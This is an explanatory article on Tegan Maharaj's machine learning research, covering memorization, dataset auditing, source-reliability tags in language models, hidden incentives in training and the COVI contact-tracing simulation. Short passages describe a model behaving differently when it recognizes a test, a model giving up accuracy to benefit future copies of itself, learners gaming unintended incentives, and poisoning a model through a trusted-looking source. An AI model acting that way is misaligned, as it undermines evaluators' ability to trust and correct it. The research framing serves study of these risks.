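# Tegan Maharaj's research and public views on responsible and safe AI

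## Who is Tegan Maharaj, and what does "ecological" mean in this research?

Tegan Maharaj is a machine learning researcher in Montréal, with posts at HEC Montréal, a French-language business school, and at Mila, the Quebec institute for artificial intelligence. In machine learning, a computer learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Maharaj studies these systems in use outside the laboratory, including which patterns they have learned, how they behave when conditions change, how they affect the people around them, and how a society could prepare for a serious failure. Most of this work is collaborative. Maharaj's doctoral thesis, *Generalizing in the Real World with Representation Learning* (2022), gathers several early papers. In it, Maharaj describes individual contributions to each paper but adds that nobody can cleanly separate them from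 the coauthors' work.

### Career and appointments

Tegan Maharaj first earned a degree in biology and computer science at Bishop's University in Quebec, according to HEC Montréal's profile page. Maharaj then completed a master's in computer science at Bishop's and a doctorate in computer engineering at Polytechnique Montréal, doing the doctoral research at Mila under Christopher Pal. The thesis is dated May 2022, and by the time of its final drafts Maharaj was already an assistant professor in the Faculty of Information at the University of Toronto.

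Much of Maharaj's later outlook already appears in the thesis. It starts from the premise that people have deployed AI systems faster than they have come to understand them, and Maharaj cites discrimination in hiring tools and in software that predicts reoffending as harms that followed. Maharaj argues that when the stakes are high, people should examine a system before deploying it. Maharaj also writes that a purely technical approach to these problems is "doomed to failure", because people build AI systems and use them on other people. The thesis still focuses mostly on technical work, because Maharaj holds that concrete progress requires engaging with the methods that dominate the field.

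Maharaj held the Toronto post for four years, according to *Tegan Maharaj*, a speaker page from MUTEK Forum, part of a Montréal digital arts festival. Neither MUTEK nor HEC Montréal dates the return to Montréal, but HEC Montréal lists a course under Maharaj's name for winter 2025, and *Tegan Maharaj* (2025), a Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) page dated 26 April, lists the new titles. Maharaj had therefore returned by early 2025, which puts the start of the Toronto post around 2021.

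Maharaj is an assistant professor in the Department of Decision Sciences at HEC Montréal. The profile page there lists two courses, Trustworthy Machine Learning (winter 2025) and Responsible AI (winter 2026). Mila's page *Tegan Maharaj* lists Maharaj as a core academic member. At Mila, Maharaj runs the ERRATA lab, whose name stands for "Ecological Risk & Responsible AI; Theory and Practice". Errata are corrections to a printed book, and the lab's tagline is "learning from mistakes".

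Maharaj's biographies repeatedly mention five outside roles, some of which appear to have ended. Maharaj was on the core team of Climate Change AI, a volunteer organization that has promoted the use of machine learning against climate change since June 2019. MUTEK calls Maharaj a "co-founding member", but Climate Change AI names Priya Donti, Lynn Kaack and David Rolnick as its co-founders and lists Maharaj among former team members. MUTEK also describes Maharaj as managing editor of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), but JMLR now lists four other people in that role. Maharaj was a fellow at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto centre for research on the social effects of technologies such as AI, but no longer appears on the institute's *Our Community* list. Maharaj is also a former fellow of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge,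 which says the work there was on using AI to forecast and mitigate risk. The fifth role is membership of Abundant Intelligences, a research programme on bringing Indigenous knowledges and AI systems together, which runs from March 2023 to February 2029.

### Three senses of "ecological"

The word "ecological" appears in the lab's name and in several of the biographies, but its meaning varies. The research statement on the Mila page lists climate change, epidemiology, ecological impact assessments and AI alignment together as "high-impact ecological problems". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and it has nothing to do with ecosystems in the ordinary sense. The word covers at least three ideas, which need to be separated because evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a program that forecasts floods well does not show that an ecologist's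 methods work on the risks of AI.

**AI as a tool for ecological problems.** Here "ecological" means that the AI is used for problems involving climate, biodiversity or the spread of disease. Maharaj's talk at MUTEK in August 2025 was about this kind of use. The announcement, MUTEK Forum's *Responsible AI for Ecological Issues, by Tegan Maharaj (Mila)* (2025), lists climate change and public health as subjects, along with the environmental impact of AI systems themselves.

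The best-known example is *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper by David Rolnick, Priya Donti, Lynn Kaack, Maharaj and many others. It identifies ways machine learning could help cut greenhouse gas emissions and help societies adapt to a changing climate, from smart grids to disaster management. A smart grid is an electricity network that uses data to keep supply and demand in balance. With better forecasts of wind and sunshine, its operator can keep fewer gas plants running in reserve, so even a modest improvement in prediction can lower emissions. The paper describes opportunities and calls on other researchers to pursue them, but it does not measure emissions saved. Climate Change AI, which grew up around the same people, warns in its principles that machine learning is no silver bullet and should not distract from other action.

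An ecologist studies an animal together with its food, neighbours and habitat. Maharaj has a similar interest in "what goes into" a deep model (a neural network with many layers). In the statement on the Mila page, this covers the data, the learning environment (how developers define the task and what they reward or penalize in training), and the society in which people will use the model, with its incentives, norms, biases and expectations of privacy. Maharaj does not call this approach ecological there, but the parallel is close enough to explain why someone with a biology degree might look at a neural network this way.

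An early paper on video, with Maharaj as first author and Anna Rohrbach and Christopher Pal among the coauthors, is an example of learning about neural networks by redesigning the test. Researchers commonly tested how well a model understood a film clip by having it write a caption and counting the words it shared with a caption written by a person, so a good caption in different words scored badly. Maharaj and the coauthors instead took sentences from the spoken descriptions that films carry for visually impaired viewers, removed a word from each, and asked models to supply it from the clip and the rest of the sentence. The resulting dataset, MovieFIB, had more than 300,000 examples. All five models they compared did significantly worse than people, and a model working from the language alone could not solve the task. Scores on the blanks also corresponded well with human judgements of the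 answers, which according to Maharaj was less true of the word-counting measures.

The surroundings include knowledge that is never recorded in a dataset. In the thesis, Maharaj complains that machine learning makes far too little room for messy data and other ways of knowing about the world. According to the MUTEK Forum biography, Maharaj is increasingly interested in including traditional ecological knowledge in modelling, with the participation of the people who hold it.

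**Ecological risk assessment** estimates how likely a living system is to be harmed and how the harm would spread through its connected parts. For a pesticide in a wetland, an assessor considers the insects it kills, the fish that eat the insects, and the birds that eat the fish. Assessing AI risk this way means examining the whole system around a faulty model as well as the model's error rate.

The idea behind this sense of "ecological" appears in *Tegan Maharaj*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Asked why AI safety matters, Maharaj says that life on earth has survived an enormous range of conditions because it had time to adapt and multiple redundancy. Redundancy means having several separate ways to perform a function, so that one failure does not end it. If one kind of pollinator dies out, a meadow with a dozen kinds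 still sets seed, but an orchard that depends on that one species may not. Human activity is already reducing the diversity of ecosystems, and Maharaj worries that AI systems could speed up change while people understand and control it less and less. By the same reasoning, someone assessing AI would ask how many hospitals or banks rely on the same model, and what they could use if it failed.

That passage states motives but gives no method or estimate. Maharaj has taken the idea further in a talk on preparing for AI disasters. Other researchers have begun to develop methods. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derived three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' theoretical models of populations and ecosystems. Maharaj did not co-write the paper, but it shows that borrowing from ecology can go beyond metaphor.

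### Generalization, distribution shift and robustness

Nearly all of this research uses three technical terms. Maharaj often explains the basics with photographs of birds, and that example can be extended to illustrate all three. Suppose a company makes a phone app that names the bird in a picture, and its developers trained it on photographs from gardens in southern Quebec in summer.

*Generalization* is performing well on examples that were not in the training data. For example, a bird-identification app generalizes when it correctly names a cardinal in a new photograph. To measure this, developers set aside some photographs before training and test the app on them afterwards. If the app misidentifies 2% of the training photographs and 10% of those set aside, the generalization gap is 8 percentage points. A large gap suggests that the app has fitted peculiarities of the training photographs.

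*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Winter comes, snow covers the gardens, and the male goldfinch has lost its bright yellow. Write *x* for a photograph and *y* for the correct name. The thesis distinguishes two ways in which the relation between training and use can change:

- In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs P(*x*) changes, while P(*y* | *x*), the probability of a name given a picture, stays as it was. Snowy photographs are a case of this. The pictures look different, but the right name for each is what it would always have been.
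- In *concept shift*, P(*y* | *x*) itself changes. If ornithologists decide that one species is really two, the same photograph can have a new correct answer.

*Robustness* means continuing to work acceptably when inputs or conditions change. An app that still names most birds correctly in January is robust to the change of season. The term means little unless someone specifies the change, since an app that copes with snow may fail on a blurred picture.

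The developers could not have learned from the summer test how the app would perform in January, because they took the test photographs from the same gardens and months as the training photographs. A good score showed only that the app worked on similar photographs. Statisticians call the underlying assumption "independent and identically distributed", meaning that every example is a separate draw from one unchanging source. Maharaj adds the "representativeness assumption", which researchers state less often, that the dataset resembles the part of the world one cares about. Garden photographs fail to meet it even in summer if people use the app in marshes. Much of Maharaj's research examines what happens in practice when assumptions like these are false.

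### The research aims

On the Future of Life Institute profile, Maharaj sets out three aims, each with a horizon of one to five years.

One aim is to better understand generalization and robustness in realistic settings, especially on data unlike the training data, through both theory and experiment. The theory would include mathematical bounds on how well a system does in the average case and on how many examples it needs. Maharaj also wants ways to measure how representative a dataset is, and proposes time-to-failure analysis, which engineers use to estimate how long a component will last. For the bird app, the analysis would estimate how far into autumn it stays useful.

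Another aim is to create practical methods for developing AI safely, with a focus on alignment and distribution shift. One method Maharaj names is unit tests, which are small, controlled tasks designed to reveal whether a learning system shows one particular behaviour. Outside auditors could run these tests so that the public doesn't have to rely on the developer's word. The methods would also include sandboxes, which are simulated settings for trying a system before its release and planning randomized trials.

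The remaining aim concerns which problems researchers choose. Maharaj argues in the thesis that machine learning has built its standards around a fairly narrow range of problems. The remedy on the profile is to define new problems that serve the common good, and to publish first results that others can try to beat. Examples include putting a price on negative externalities, the costs that a transaction imposes on people outside it, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory, and estimating how climate change, pollution, an epidemic or polarizing recommendations affect a single person. Maharaj and colleagues made an early attempt at this sort of problem in their COVID-19 contact-tracing work, where they predicted each phone user's risk of infecting others.

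## What do neural networks learn from flawed or unfamiliar data?

Large datasets contain mistakes and unusual examples. In a collection of a million bird photographs, some will be mislabeled, some will be too blurred to use, and some will show rare species that look like little else in the collection. Researchers therefore need to know what a neural network learns from such examples, as well as whether the dataset is representative. Three experiments from 2017 to 2023 address this, all led by other researchers with Maharaj as a coauthor. Mila's list of Maharaj's publications has two entries for 2025 and 2026, both international reports on priorities for AI safety research that do not extend these experiments.

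### Simple patterns first

A neural network has many adjustable values called parameters. Training changes them a little at a time to reduce the *loss*, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. One pass through all the training examples is an *epoch*. According to traditional theory, a network with more parameters than examples can memorize the examples and will then do badly on new ones, but deep networks often do well on new ones anyway. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues made this harder to explain. They trained networks on images with random labels, which a network can only learn by memorizing them, and training took not much longer than usual. Networks that memorize noise this easily might also be memorizing real data.

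*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise. Maharaj was the seventh of eleven authors. The team used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They made the noise by either replacing the images with random pixels or assigning the labels at random. They defined memorization informally as whatever a network does when trained only on noise.

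In one test they trained a two-layer network for a single epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random images, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. If the network were storing answers one by one, every example should be equally hard, so the easy examples suggest that it was using patterns that many examples share. Adding training data also slowed learning far more when the data were noise. A new picture of a 7 mostly repeats information from earlier 7s, but the network has to store each random picture separately.

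The clearest evidence came from experiments in which the researchers gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples. They tracked accuracy on the training set and on separate validation images. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then declined as the network fitted the random labels. The network had learned the general patterns first and then memorized the wrong answers, losing some of what it had already learned.

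They also measured how complicated the network's solution became. An image *x* is a *critical sample* if the network gives a different answer for some nearby image *x̂*, where "nearby" means that no pixel differs by more than a small amount *r*:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖∞ ≤ *r*

The researchers set *r* at 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice. The *critical sample ratio* is the share of images for which a search finds such a neighbour. A high ratio means the boundaries between the network's categories are close to many images. The ratio rose sharply as the network went from fitting real patterns to fitting noise.

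Some training techniques reduce memorization more than they reduce useful learning. The most effective in the comparison was *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. With suitable settings, dropout lowered the network's accuracy on randomly labelled training images and left its validation accuracy on real images about the same. A developer whose dataset contains errors could therefore use dropout, or stop training early, to limit how many of them the network memorizes. Shrinking the network is less promising. On MNIST, larger networks did best when the data contained noise, possibly because spare capacity lets a network store the noise without disturbing the rest of what it learns. The researchers did not see this effect for random labels on CIFAR-10.

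The experiments used small networks and two tidy image collections. Random labels are a convenient kind of error to study, but real mistakes often have a pattern. If volunteers regularly confuse one sparrow species with another, a network may learn that mistake as early as it learns correct patterns, because the mistake is also a simple pattern. Arpit and colleagues also left open why networks that can memorize find solutions that generalize.

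David Krueger and several of the same coauthors had given a 2017 workshop paper the blunter title *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*. Later work has made the contrast between learning and memorizing less sharp. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". In summarizing earlier research, *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) restates the finding that networks learn general concepts early, but doesn't test it again. It also cites evidence that a network needs some memorization to reach high accuracy on new data. This could be because some examples fit no shared pattern. If the training set has only one photograph of a rare bird, for example, a network that doesn't memorize it will probably misname the bird in the next photograph. Researchers still disagree about where in a network memorization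 happens, with some evidence pointing to the last layers and other evidence to neurons scattered throughout.

### Sorting examples by their loss curves

If a network learns ordinary examples early and wrong labels late, the timing provides information about each example. Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, used such information to audit datasets. Most large datasets lack complete metadata, or data about the data, such as where a photograph came from or whether its label is reliable. Developers had usually looked for one kind of problem at a time, which can backfire. Discarding every high-loss example as mislabelled also removes correctly labelled rare birds, while concentrating training on high-loss examples because they seem the most instructive gives extra weight to mistakes.

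The method has four steps:

1. Collect *probes*, which are examples whose kind is already known. The researchers used 250 of each kind. To make mislabelled probes, their software swapped labels at random, and to make corrupted ones it added noise to the images. They chose typical and atypical probes with an existing score for how easily a network classifies an image it did not train on. They also included out-of-distribution probes, pictures unlike those in the dataset.
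2. Mix the probes into the training set, train the network, and record the loss of every example at the end of each epoch. The resulting list of numbers is the example's *loss curve*.
3. Take an example of unknown kind and calculate the distance between its loss curve and that of every probe. For curves *s* and *g*, the distance is √Σ(*s*ₜ − *g*ₜ)², where *t* runs over the epochs.
4. Find the 20 nearest probes and count them by kind. If 14 of the 20 are mislabelled, the example has an estimated 70% probability of being mislabelled too.

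This illustration uses invented losses, with three epochs, six probes, and the three nearest probes in place of 20. The example to classify is a photograph labeled "goldfinch", whose losses are 2.6, 2.3 and 1.6.

| Probe (invented values) | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Distance from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.97 |
| Typical B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.80 |
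| Atypical A | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.34 |
| Atypical B | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.60 |
| Mislabelled A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.81 |
| Mislabelled B | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.47 |

The distance to Mislabelled A is √(0.4² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = √0.66 ≈ 0.81. Two of the three nearest probes are mislabelled and one is atypical, so the method gives a two-thirds probability that the label is wrong and a one-third probability that the image shows an unusual goldfinch. After a single epoch the choice would have been much harder, because the image's loss of 2.6 is equally far from Atypical A's 2.2 and Mislabelled A's 3.0. The later losses separate the two categories because the network gradually learns the unusual birds but makes much slower progress on the wrong labels.

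Siddiqui and colleagues ran experiments on six image datasets. On ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, they tested the method on 250 further examples of each kind. It sorted about 82% of them correctly among the four kinds with the most distinct curves, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding mislabelled and out-of-distribution examples lowered accuracy to about 78%, because the curves for those two kinds overlap. The drop is small, but confusing these two kinds is a problem for an auditor, who would want to correct a wrong label and might want to keep an unfamiliar picture.

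The researchers also used the probabilities to repair labels during training:

corrected label = P(clean) × recorded label + P(noisy) × network's prediction

The more an example's curve resembles those of the mislabelled probes, the less weight its recorded label gets in training. When nearly all the labels were noise, networks trained this way reached about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 16.5% on the harder CIFAR-100, while a specialized method by Arazo and colleagues reached 47% and 6.5%. At other noise levels, the general method did roughly as well as the specialized ones. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs from the web with many wrong labels, the team trained only on the tenth of each batch that seemed correctly labelled but not yet learned. Training was about ten times as fast as when they used a random tenth.

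In another test, the researchers looked for minority groups, examples that break a dataset's usual correlations, such as a waterbird photographed on land. The method found them at least as well as an established technique, but for this task the researchers used a whole validation set with known groups as probes. The method saves much less human labour if someone must first label the groups.

All of this work used images, and the method depends on different kinds of example having different curves. It also has no category for a problem that nobody has made a probe for. The nearest-neighbour rule assigns an example with such a problem to one of the existing kinds, so if the network learned the volunteers' sparrow mistake early, the method could label it typical. The method is best suited to producing a short list of examples for a person to inspect.

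Maharaj coauthored *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), which applied the standards of archivists and librarians to 25 machine learning datasets. It found that machine learning researchers struggle to apply those standards, partly because machine learning and data curation use some of the same words with different meanings. For *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), much the same team assessed 60 datasets published between 2021 and 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They concluded that dataset makers should document more about environmental footprint, ethical considerations and data management. Their scores measure documentation, so a dataset could score well and still have many wrong labels.

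### Reliability tags in language models

Language models learn from both encyclopedias and rumours, usually without labels to tell them apart. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Egor Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked whether a model can learn signs of a source's reliability during training and then absorb more from text that carries those signs. They informally define a model as having *internalized* a statement if it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that had internalized the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would tell a visitor to go to Italy to see it. Maharaj's contribution was helping to rewrite the paper to make it easier to follow.

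The main experiment used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model, and facts about 4,000 famous people. The researchers replaced each name with a meaningless alias, such as *xyz*, and wrote six questions per person about things like occupation and nationality. Separate lines of text, called definitions, linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with a tag, a random six-character string that initially meant nothing to the model. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, *qwerty* is the tag.

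The researchers then fine-tuned the model, which means that they trained an existing model further on new material, in two stages:

- **Stage 1** combined definitions with questions and answers. When a definition carried the reliable tag, the answers always fitted the person it named, so if *xyz* was Cleopatra, the model also read that *xyz* was a queen. When a definition carried the unreliable tag, the answers never fitted. It might link *abc* to Socrates while the answers placed *abc* in the United Kingdom.
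- **Stage 2** contained only definitions, for new aliases and new people, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. Every definition now named the right person.

The researchers then asked the model about the people from stage 2. It gave more correct answers about those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs with different tags and aliases. The model had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, so the tags affected how much it later used the content. *Meta-learning* means learning how to learn, and researchers normally design an algorithm to produce it. Here ordinary training produced it, so the researchers call it implicit.

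The gap widened when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. But on those questions, definitions with a brand-new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. The model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, a narrower skill than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the reliable tag did better.

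The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. The researchers also found it in Llama 2, in a small language model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image network that worked with grids of handwritten digits. But it mostly vanished unless the person's name came last in the definition, and it weakened when the model processed more examples per update. It also did not appear when T5, a language model of a different design, was trained in two stages on questions about books and films.

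A possible explanation involves *gradients*, the directions in which training adjusts the parameters. If learning "*xyz* is Cleopatra" moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as learning that *xyz* was a queen, then training on the definition alone will improve the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angle between the two directions before the model had trained on any stage 2 definitions, and found a smaller angle for definitions with the reliable tag. A different measure, the squared distance between gradients, did not show this, and the researchers say they have no conclusive explanation.

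Their data were artificial, with tags far cleaner than the cues in real web text, and their models were small by 2026 standards. The researchers expected the effect to become more common as models and datasets grow, so the modest gap in their results is a poor guide to the effect's size in current systems.

If a model absorbs more from sources that have proved reliable, developers could reduce misinformation and bias by fine-tuning it on carefully checked text under a recognizable marker. But a model can also absorb falsehoods from a source that is usually reliable. In one variation, definitions under the reliable tag were correct for 95% of people, and the model internalized the false definitions under that tag more than the true ones under the unreliable tag, even though its training answers contradicted the false definitions. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a lot of accurate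 text in a distinctive style and then adding lies. A model could also be misled by accident, because widespread conspiracy theories support one another and may therefore look consistent to it.

The paper also raises concerns about what a model might learn about itself. Training text includes descriptions of how developers train and test language models, and a model that absorbed them well might recognize a test and behave differently in it. The paper gives this as a possible reason to remove some such material from training data. Its most speculative concern involves functional decision theory, a philosophical account of rational choice that encourages agents to cooperate with others like themselves. A language model is trained only to predict the next piece of text, which gives it no obvious reason to plan ahead. If it internalized this theory, though, it might give up some accuracy now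 to make later text easier for future copies of itself to predict. The experiments did not test for such behaviour, but the paper points to small tests that could model it. Krueger, Maharaj and Jan Leike built those tests in 2020 to study auto-induced distributional shift, where a system's own outputs change the data it later meets.

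## How can an AI system's effects be tested before it is widely used?

Developers usually test a model on data that its own outputs have not affected. Once people use the model, its outputs may change the data it receives. For example, a news app that keeps recommending crime stories may make its readers more interested in crime, so that they differ from the readers in its training data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect *auto-induced distributional shift* in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

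Such a shift can be welcome. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so the crashes it predicts don't happen. It is a problem when a system can improve its score this way and nobody intended it to. Suppose a developer judges a news app by how accurately it predicts clicks. The app's score rises equally whether it gets better at predicting its readers or makes them easier to predict, for instance by narrowing their interests or driving away people whose clicks are hard to guess.

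### A unit test with four payoffs

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would raise a system's score but the system would not learn it, even with unlimited training. This often happens because training is *myopic*, meaning that it counts only the immediate result. If a change in readers would raise the score only next month, myopic training does not reward the system for causing it. Developers may rely on this without realizing it, and a change in the training method can then reveal the incentive.

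To detect this, the researchers built a unit test from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here a single learner plays against its own previous move:

reward = I(previous move was "cooperate") − ½ · I(current move is "cooperate") − ½

I(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, which gives four payoffs:

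| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation is still the unwanted behaviour in this test, because the researchers set the training to count only the current reward. A learner passes if it mostly defects. Cooperating corresponds to a news app accepting worse predictions now to make its readers more predictable later.

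With ordinary training, learners almost always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and which developers use to tune settings such as the size of each training step. After a fixed number of steps, it ranks the learners by their latest reward, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly varies every learner's settings.

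Suppose two of ten learners happen to cooperate steadily. Because they also cooperated in the previous round, each now earns 0, while the steady defectors earn −½. The outer loop copies the cooperators, even though the training inside the loop pushes every learner towards defecting. Learners trained this way often failed the test, although the reward was unchanged. Failures were more common in large populations, where a chance cooperator is more likely to appear, and with short intervals between rankings, which give the loop more opportunities to copy one.

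In a second unit test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If the first number normally has variance σ² and the second has variance 1, guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of σ² + 1 per round. Guessing just over 0.5 for the second gives about 1.25 once the first number has stopped varying. Changing the task therefore lowers the error whenever σ² is above 0.25. Again, learners passed with ordinary training and often failed with the outer loop.

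A system can also fail without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move from experience, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs of the game. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly received a reward of 0 when it cooperated and −½ when it defected. Its estimates credited the current move with a reward that came from the previous one. Setting a system to value only immediate reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way.

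The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after each move. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner to arrive, so the learner that cooperated gains no advantage in the rankings. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation in the game still reached 20% with ten learners and a ranking after every step.

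### From the unit test to news feeds

The researchers also simulated a news feed. At each step, a reader arrives, the system chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Seeing an article raises that type of reader's interest in its topic, which is a concept shift. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return, and others become less likely to. This changes the mix of readers, which is a covariate shift.

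Population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and altered readers' interests more. In most runs, a single type of reader dominated after a few hundred steps. More accurate predictions could have caused some of the extra change, so the researchers compared systems at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. Context swapping did not work well here.

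Krueger and colleagues built the shift into this simulation, so the results don't measure how much real news feeds change their readers. They do show that changing the training method, while keeping the same measure of success, can make a system exploit such a shift. A failed unit test is therefore a good reason to examine a training method more closely. Passing is weaker evidence, since context swapping worked in both unit tests and then failed in a slightly richer simulation.

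Studies of real recommendation systems often conflict on how recommendations affect the diversity of what people consume, according to the review in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026). Recommendations can widen each person's choices while concentrating overall demand, as when every user of a music service discovers the same new artists. Other studies found that recommendations narrowed individual choices. With news, the effects depended on readers' existing views and on the system's design. Even if people's tastes clearly changed, that would not show whether training had rewarded the system for changing them. To find out, researchers would need to compare versions of one system trained in different ways, which usually requires the company's cooperation.

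### Simulating a contact-tracing app

Maharaj and a large team at Mila and elsewhere faced the same kind of feedback loop in 2020, when they designed COVI, a COVID-19 app for Canada. Each phone would estimate how infectious its owner was and send risk messages to the phones of recent contacts, which would then update their own estimates. People who received warnings might stay at home, which would change who met whom.

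Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2020) built *COVI-AgentSim* to try out such apps. It is an agent-based simulation, a computer model that follows many individuals and their interactions to show what happens to the whole population. Its simulated people have ages, medical conditions, homes and workplaces based on census data and surveys. The virus can pass between two people who spend at least 15 minutes within two metres of each other. The simulation also includes some of the ways an app can go wrong, such as tests that miss 67% of infections four days after exposure, people who ignore advice, and people who report symptoms they don't have.

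The team compared three approaches with a baseline of mild social distancing and no tracing:

- **Binary tracing**, the usual method in 2020, tells all recent contacts of a person who tests positive to quarantine.
- **Rule-based tracing** also uses symptoms, medical conditions and risk messages, and gives graded advice according to rules written by hand.
- **Proactive tracing** uses similar information, but a neural network estimates the risk. Bengio, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Infectiousness for Proactive Contact Tracing*, tested two network designs, Deep Sets and Set Transformer. Maharaj was one of five equal first authors.

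The main measure was R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Small differences in R matter because they compound. If 100 people are infected and R is 1.2, the tenth round of transmission infects about 620 people, but if R is 0.9 it infects about 35. A lockdown also lowers R, so the researchers compared the methods at equal average numbers of daily contacts. These are the results when 60% of people used the app:

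| Method | Reduction in R compared with no tracing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10.7% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Rule-based | 17.4% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Binary | 12% | Bengio and colleagues |
| Proactive, Set Transformer | 25% | Bengio and colleagues |
| Proactive, Deep Sets | 31% | Bengio and colleagues |

The neural networks also told far fewer healthy people to quarantine than binary tracing did. All the methods did worse with fewer users, because the app can register an encounter only if both people have it. At 60% adoption the app can register about 36% of encounters, and at 30% only about 9%.

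In a separate cost analysis, rule-based tracing saved about 58 years of healthy life in a simulated population of 3,000, compared with 10 for binary tracing, but it also kept more people off work. Each healthy year saved cost about $13,000 in lost work with rule-based tracing and $22,300 with binary tracing. The second figure has a standard error of $15,500, so the difference in cost-effectiveness is uncertain.

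Auto-induced distributional shift complicated the training of the neural networks. The simulator records each person's true infectiousness, which a real phone could not measure. If the team had generated all the training data with an app that used these true values, the app might have stopped outbreaks early, and the data would have lacked the longer outbreaks that the network's own mistakes would allow. The researchers therefore added errors to the true values, trained a network on the resulting outbreaks, ran the simulation again with the app using that network, and trained the network further on the new data. Three rounds gave a good balance between performance and the amount of computation.

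### Checks against real data, and the end of COVI

Gupta and colleagues compared hospital admissions and deaths in a simulated population of 30,000 with those in Quebec's first wave, after lockdown began. The curves matched well, but the researchers had adjusted the simulator to resemble real outbreaks, so this was not an independent prediction. Other statistics matched less closely. Simulated people had about 16 contacts a day, compared with 13 in a published survey, and 56% of simulated transmission happened before symptoms, compared with a published estimate of 44%. The ranking of the tracing methods is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, because it held when the team varied the share of infections without symptoms from 0 to 100% and the share of people infected at the start from 0.1% to 12.8%.

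None of these checks tested how people would respond to the app. Quebec's hospital records contain no information about how people respond to an app's milder advice. For these milder levels, the researchers assumed that each cut contacts by half as much as the next stricter level, and they acknowledged that they had no behavioural research to support this. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *In Response to Mila's Proposal for a Contact Tracing App* (2020) made a similar criticism, that the team seemed not to have tested whether its recommendations changed behaviour. It also objected that the team had trained the system on synthetic data and not released its code. The team later published code for both the simulator and the predictor.

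Privacy was a further concern. COVI would have kept sensitive information on each phone unless its owner chose to share it, and risk messages would have carried only a coarse risk level. Even so, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2020) warned in *COVI White Paper* that technology could not remove every risk. For example, staff at a hotel with 1,000 rooms could find out which guests were infected using only ten phones running the app. They would switch on a different combination of phones outside each room, since ten phones allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If a guest later tested positive, the set of phones that received a warning would identify the room. The white paper concluded that protection against such attacks would have to come partly from law and public scrutiny.

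COVI was never deployed, so its benefits have been estimated only in simulation. According to a 14 July 2020 addendum to the white paper, the Canadian government had declined to endorse COVI and would promote another app, and the team was withdrawing COVI to avoid splitting users between apps.

### Evidence from a system in use

The builder of a simulator decides how its parts are connected. In COVI-AgentSim, symptoms are bound to be informative because the team programmed infection to cause them. Records from a working institution can show that a supposed connection is weak or missing. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) looked for such a connection in the records of 277 families at an agency in the American Midwest. Maharaj was the third of four authors. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a 2021 American Civil Liberties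 Union survey found that 26 US states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

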